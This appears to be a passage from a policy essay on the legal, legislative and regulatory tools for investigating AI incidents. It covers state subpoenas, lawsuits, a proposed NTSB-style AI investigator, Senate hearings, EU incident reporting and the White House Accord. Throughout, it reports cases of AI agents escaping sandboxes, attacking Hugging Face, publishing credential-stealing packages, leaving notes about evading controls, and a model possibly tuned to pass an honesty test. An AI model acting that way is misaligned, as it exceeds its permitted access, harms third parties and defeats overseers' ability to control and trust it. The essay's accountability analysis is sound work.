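Whitmer's group is also helping with a far more ambitious case. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the group among the lawyers for four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and that they quote executives' warnings of catastrophe. By the next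 day, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. A warning is much weaker ground for a lawsuit than a broken promise, and executives who expect plaintiffs to quote them may become less frank about danger.

### What attorneys general can demand

State attorneys general can compel a company to hand over evidence that watchdogs can only ask for. Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, reports that 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face hack. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that they wanted every record, including any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls.

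A demand like this makes deleting documents legally dangerous, though it doesn't give the states any of them. It was worth making early because some of OpenAI's records from before the July repair may already have been lost.

Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI and issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack*. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then revealed that he had also subpoenaed the company.

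California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had assured people that it tested models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring. The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law, not SB 53, although plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge breaches of other laws. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) confirms that the state is asking a court to order changes to how OpenAI operates.

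In the complaint, Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In September, OpenAI had publicly described six further cases. The two figures may not count the same kind of event, but the difference suggests that a subpoena can reveal much more than a company volunteers.

Even so, Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's allegations, and at least one needs checking. The state says OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert led its staff to the evidence.

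Other states have focused on what OpenAI told consumers. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. Eight more states filed suits on 14 October, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes another from Texas. Consumer protection law works well for these cases because a state can use a company's published safety claims against it without a special law on AI.

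The suits contain less separate evidence than their number suggests. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight October suits shared the same lawyers and contained long identical passages. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that Arkansas, which filed one of the eight, wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models. If a court counted each misled user as a violation, 100 users would bring the penalty to $1 million, the maximum for one breach of SB 53.

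Most state attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular technology company brings publicity, which is a reason to read their press releases cautiously. But Bonta is a Democrat and the 15 who wrote in August are Republicans, so both parties share the concern.

### What insiders can reveal

Some broken promises cannot be detected from outside the company, so only an employee can expose them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

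In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had threatened, in its exit documents, to take back shares that departing staff had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted within days that the company should never have had such a provision. OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares, and released most of them from the ban on criticizing the company. The documents were much harder to dispute than a former employee's memory of a conversation would have been.

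SB 53 now protects AI employees whose jobs involve managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. They must report it to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, so the law doesn't protect someone who takes the same evidence to a newspaper. It might not protect an engineer on an unrelated team who notices that a monitor is off. Large developers must also give covered staff a way to raise concerns anonymously.

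Outside critics can come under pressure too. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode during its lawsuit with Elon Musk and asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, the state safety bill. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin called the subpoena intimidation, while OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding the groups that had sided with Musk. Questions about funding were reasonable in that lawsuit, but it is hard to see why OpenAI needed the messages about SB 53.

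### Has the pressure changed what companies do?

The clearest change was to OpenAI's exit agreements. The company acted within days of the reporting, addressed the exact fault that *Vox* had revealed, and conceded that the provision was wrong. The admission to California about 80 losses of control also seems to have resulted directly from pressure, because the state had demanded the information.

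Pressure probably affected OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, but it is hard to tell how much. On 24 July, Fortune reported that other executives had demanded details, and OpenAI promised a technical report the same day. OpenAI was already investigating and might have published one anyway. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) describes the first detailed account, a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference on 5 August. The 15 attorneys general had written to the company two days earlier, but their letter is unlikely to have prompted the talk, which OpenAI had almost certainly planned before then.

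It is also unclear what prompted the controls OpenAI announced on 18 November, including training without live internet access. California had sued two days earlier, but OpenAI had described its work on the same defences on 23 October, so the suit cannot have prompted that work. The earlier subpoenas or LASST's lawsuit might have, but OpenAI also had a strong reason of its own after a research model got online in September.

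xAI's later conduct is the most ambiguous. Gallagher reports that it went on to release Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent on the MASK test, just inside the limit that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison only makes sense if it is the share of lies.) AI Lab Watch's criticism may have made xAI take its limit seriously. It is also possible that the company adjusted the model until it barely passed, or that a general-purpose model simply lies less on this test than one built for coding. A watchdog could narrow this down by giving both models fresh questions of the same kind. If Grok 4.1 Thinking did much worse on those than on the published test, xAI had probably trained it to pass.

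## Who can compel answers, and who holds governments to their promises?

An AI company can refuse an outside investigator's requests. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the agents had learned to misbehave, and METR could do little except tell readers about the exclusion.

Some public bodies can demand records. State attorneys general have done so, and in October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). But an agency that enforces the law mainly needs to know whether a company broke it, and the answer may not explain why 700 agents joined an attack or show whether the repair will hold.

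### An accident investigator for AI

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts of an AI incident. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes their proposal for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB can subpoena evidence and question employees, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. The AI body would have similar powers and enough staff to examine the systems involved, and could bring in experts such as METR. To limit the burden on companies, it would investigate only after a clear trigger and examine only that incident.

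In the Hugging Face case, such a body could have ordered OpenAI in July to preserve its models, the agents' message board and whatever survived from before the repair. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, but the body could have required access to it and replayed the incident. It could also have questioned, under oath, the staff who were on call on 27 June.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether earlier incidents should have warned OpenAI, how long detection took and what would change before the models ran again. OpenAI addressed much of this in its August report. An official investigator would still be useful because it could check OpenAI's answers against the original records.

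An AI investigator would lack some advantages that air crash investigators have. Airliner crashes are obvious, but OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face, so an AI investigator would often depend on companies to detect and report incidents. Regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders, while no general American rule specifies which transcripts AI developers must keep. Crash investigators can also often trace an accident to a broken part, whereas Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, even with the model and all its training records.

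The NTSB can't fine anyone or write safety rules, but the Federal Aviation Administration can turn its recommendations into rules that bind every airline. The biggest difference for an AI board is that frontier AI has no equivalent regulator in the United States, so a company could ignore the board's advice. The board's findings would still give courts, legislators and other developers a more reliable account of what happened than they have now.

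Members of Congress have also proposed two bipartisan bills, both from 23 July, which Buie-Moltz describes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal officials intervene in an emergency, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes an audit bill of the same date, apparently the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the government should examine systemic failures and use what it learns to write regulation. Congress may be better placed to do this broader work than an investigator confined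 to a single incident.

### Would an investigator make companies more secretive?

Timothy Laseter, a professor of practice at the University of Virginia's business school, fears that companies will hide problems if reporting them could lead to punishment or a shutdown. Buie-Moltz quotes him as saying that policy should above all maximise rapid disclosure. His objection is serious because an incident inside a company's network may have no outside witnesses.

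Aviation separates the search for causes from the search for someone to blame. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence. An AI investigator could follow the same rule. AI's voluntary system discourages openness because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

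Laseter also thinks AI changes too fast for the oversight methods used on mature technologies. NTSB investigations of major crashes commonly take a year or more, and a developer would have replaced the model several times by then. But the board usually publishes preliminary facts within weeks, and an AI investigator could do the same. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company could send a short notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with containing an incident.

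Secrecy is harder to deal with. The investigator would handle unreleased models and unpatched security flaws, which thieves would badly want. It could reduce the risk of theft by examining models on the company's premises. It would also have to withhold some findings, but the investigator, rather than the company, would decide which ones. That would be a large improvement on METR's terms at OpenAI.

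The shortage of experts would affect an official investigator too. Hiring METR would help, but METR has ties to the industry. The investigator would need some permanent staff who can judge a contractor's work.

### The Senate's questions

In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. His letter to Sam Altman requested internal communications, technical information and the reasons for the leadership's decisions by 1 October, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Hawley accused the company of withholding important details from its technical report and complained that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into the events before and after the attack. The letter contained 16 questions, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

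ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. An OpenAI spokesperson answered both inquiries by saying the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. This did not address Hawley's complaint about what the report left out.

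House Democrats also sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, with 51 signatures in total, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such letters put political pressure on a company but, unlike a subpoena, don't legally require it to answer.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Private meetings are a poor substitute for testimony, because the public can't compare what the company said in them with what it said elsewhere.

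The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists witnesses from outside the frontier developers: METR's president, Chris Painter; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research; Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm; Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos; and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

Hobbhahn recommended that the law require embedded evaluations while companies develop models and use them internally. He also wanted companies to preserve agents' chains of thought. Both measures would give investigators much better evidence, though Apollo would probably gain work from the first. Ohm thought existing law could already do a good deal, through the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices and through ordinary negligence claims. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which lawmakers defined with human offenders in mind.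 He urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove fault.

The senators disagreed about what to do. Hawley said he would introduce a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked colleagues to support a different bill that he and Hawley had sponsored, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. Other Republicans, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed competition with China.

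New York City's council got a better response from the companies than Hawley did. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath at the council's hearing on 5 October, and that the council subpoenaed SpaceXAI. It may have helped that the council was willing to use a subpoena, though companies may also find a city council less threatening than a Senate investigation.

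### What the EU learns, and what the public sees

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay".

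In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the main rules for "high-risk" systems, but not the duty on frontier developers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

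But the Act's definition of a serious incident fits AI agents poorly. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the attack on Hugging Face might not count. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. Signatories to the code have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

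The Act might also not cover a model that a company never puts on the European market. OpenAI's internal-only model led the attack on Hugging Face, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, also took part. LawAI argues that because Sol was involved, the Act covers the whole incident, including the internal model's conduct. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting.

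OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack and the takeover of the German wiki. LawAI says the company did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the June incident at the Australian government portal. The vague definition may partly explain the missing report, and the Commission could fix the definition by stating plainly that attacks by a model count.

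The public sees very little of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying such reports are "not just a tick-box". But the Commission would not give the date of OpenAI's report, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met any deadline. EU residents have a right to request Commission documents, though the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation. Withholding only the date would be much harder to justify. Consumer organisations can also now bring collective claims under the Act, according to A&O Shearman, and these claims might force the disclosure of more evidence.

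A report's usefulness also depends on the investigation that follows. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the American state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. LawAI wants California to let its emergency services office compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts and publish findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. Since OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, this would achieve much of what Arnold and Llerena want without waiting for Congress.

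### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets the message to companies as a call to press ahead and police themselves.

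The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The first two columns below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could ask for | What the deadline leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of its head and its written powers | Whether it can stop a test or a release |
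| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms | What it will examine, when it will finish and who will read the result |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The published roadmap | How specific it must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards themselves | How strict they must be |
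| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | The date of the meeting and who attended | Whether the public will learn what it found |

A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31. OpenAI and Anthropic could name groups they already work with, such as METR, even though METR has said that its evaluations are not audits. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since an auditor could start work in December, a month before the company must have the minimum standards it will be judged against. And each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

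In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's AI task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents. A task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one, so watchdogs need to find out whether the process exists, who receives the reports and what happens to a company that sends none.

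The administration has been less open about its own testing. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use test results to learn what a model can do. It is much harder to justify withholding which agencies run the tests, which companies take part and what happens when a model does badly.

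### How outsiders can check a government

Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and the requester can sue if it refuses or misses the deadline. Agencies may withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information, but they must release the rest of a record if they can reasonably separate it. Requests for the framework's rules and the dates of tests are therefore more likely to succeed than requests for the results. The law doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, so requests should go to the agencies that do the work.

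Congress can go further by questioning officials under oath, but the administration now gets early notice of some of Congress's inquiries. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered federal contractors on 20 November to tell the White House "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. An AI company with government contracts could therefore have to report questions about federal testing, which would give officials a chance to object before Congress received any documents.

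Lawsuits work better for obtaining documents than for enforcing voluntary promises. A court can order an agency to release a record, and sometimes to meet a deadline set by statute. But it is very unlikely to order a company to hire an auditor because of an accord that both sides call voluntary.

Published deadlines take almost no effort to check. The White House announced the Accord's dates in a post on X, so a watchdog should save a copy now. In early January, the watchdog could ask all six companies and the task force who the auditors are and what they can see, then publish the replies side by side, including any refusals.

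Governments can also change their own deadlines, so the original dates are worth recording. The EU's main high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law published only nine days earlier postponed most of them. One of the Commission's next deadlines is 2 September 2027, for guidance on how companies should monitor AI systems after putting them on the market.

### When a government's own test goes wrong

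The UK's AI Security Institute was commendably open about its mistakes after its July tests. But it investigated itself and then chose METR, which it has helped to fund, to review the transcripts.

Britain's institute is part of a government department, so a parliamentary committee can question its leaders and the public can request its records. If the department refuses a request, the Information Commissioner can order it to release the records, subject to exemptions such as national security. But neither the committee nor the commissioner has the staff to replay an incident and test the institute's explanation.

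More governments are likely to face this question. Germany decided in June to set up an AI security institute, according to LawAI, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would have the US Department of Energy test AI models. If a model escaped from a test at the department, an investigator based there would have to judge colleagues. Congress dealt with the same conflict in the 1970s by separating the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, whose agencies the board often has to criticise. An AI investigator would need similar independence, and explicit authority to investigate government tests as well as companies. In the meantime, the British institute could ask a parliamentary committee to choose the next reviewer, and publish the terms of the review before it begins.
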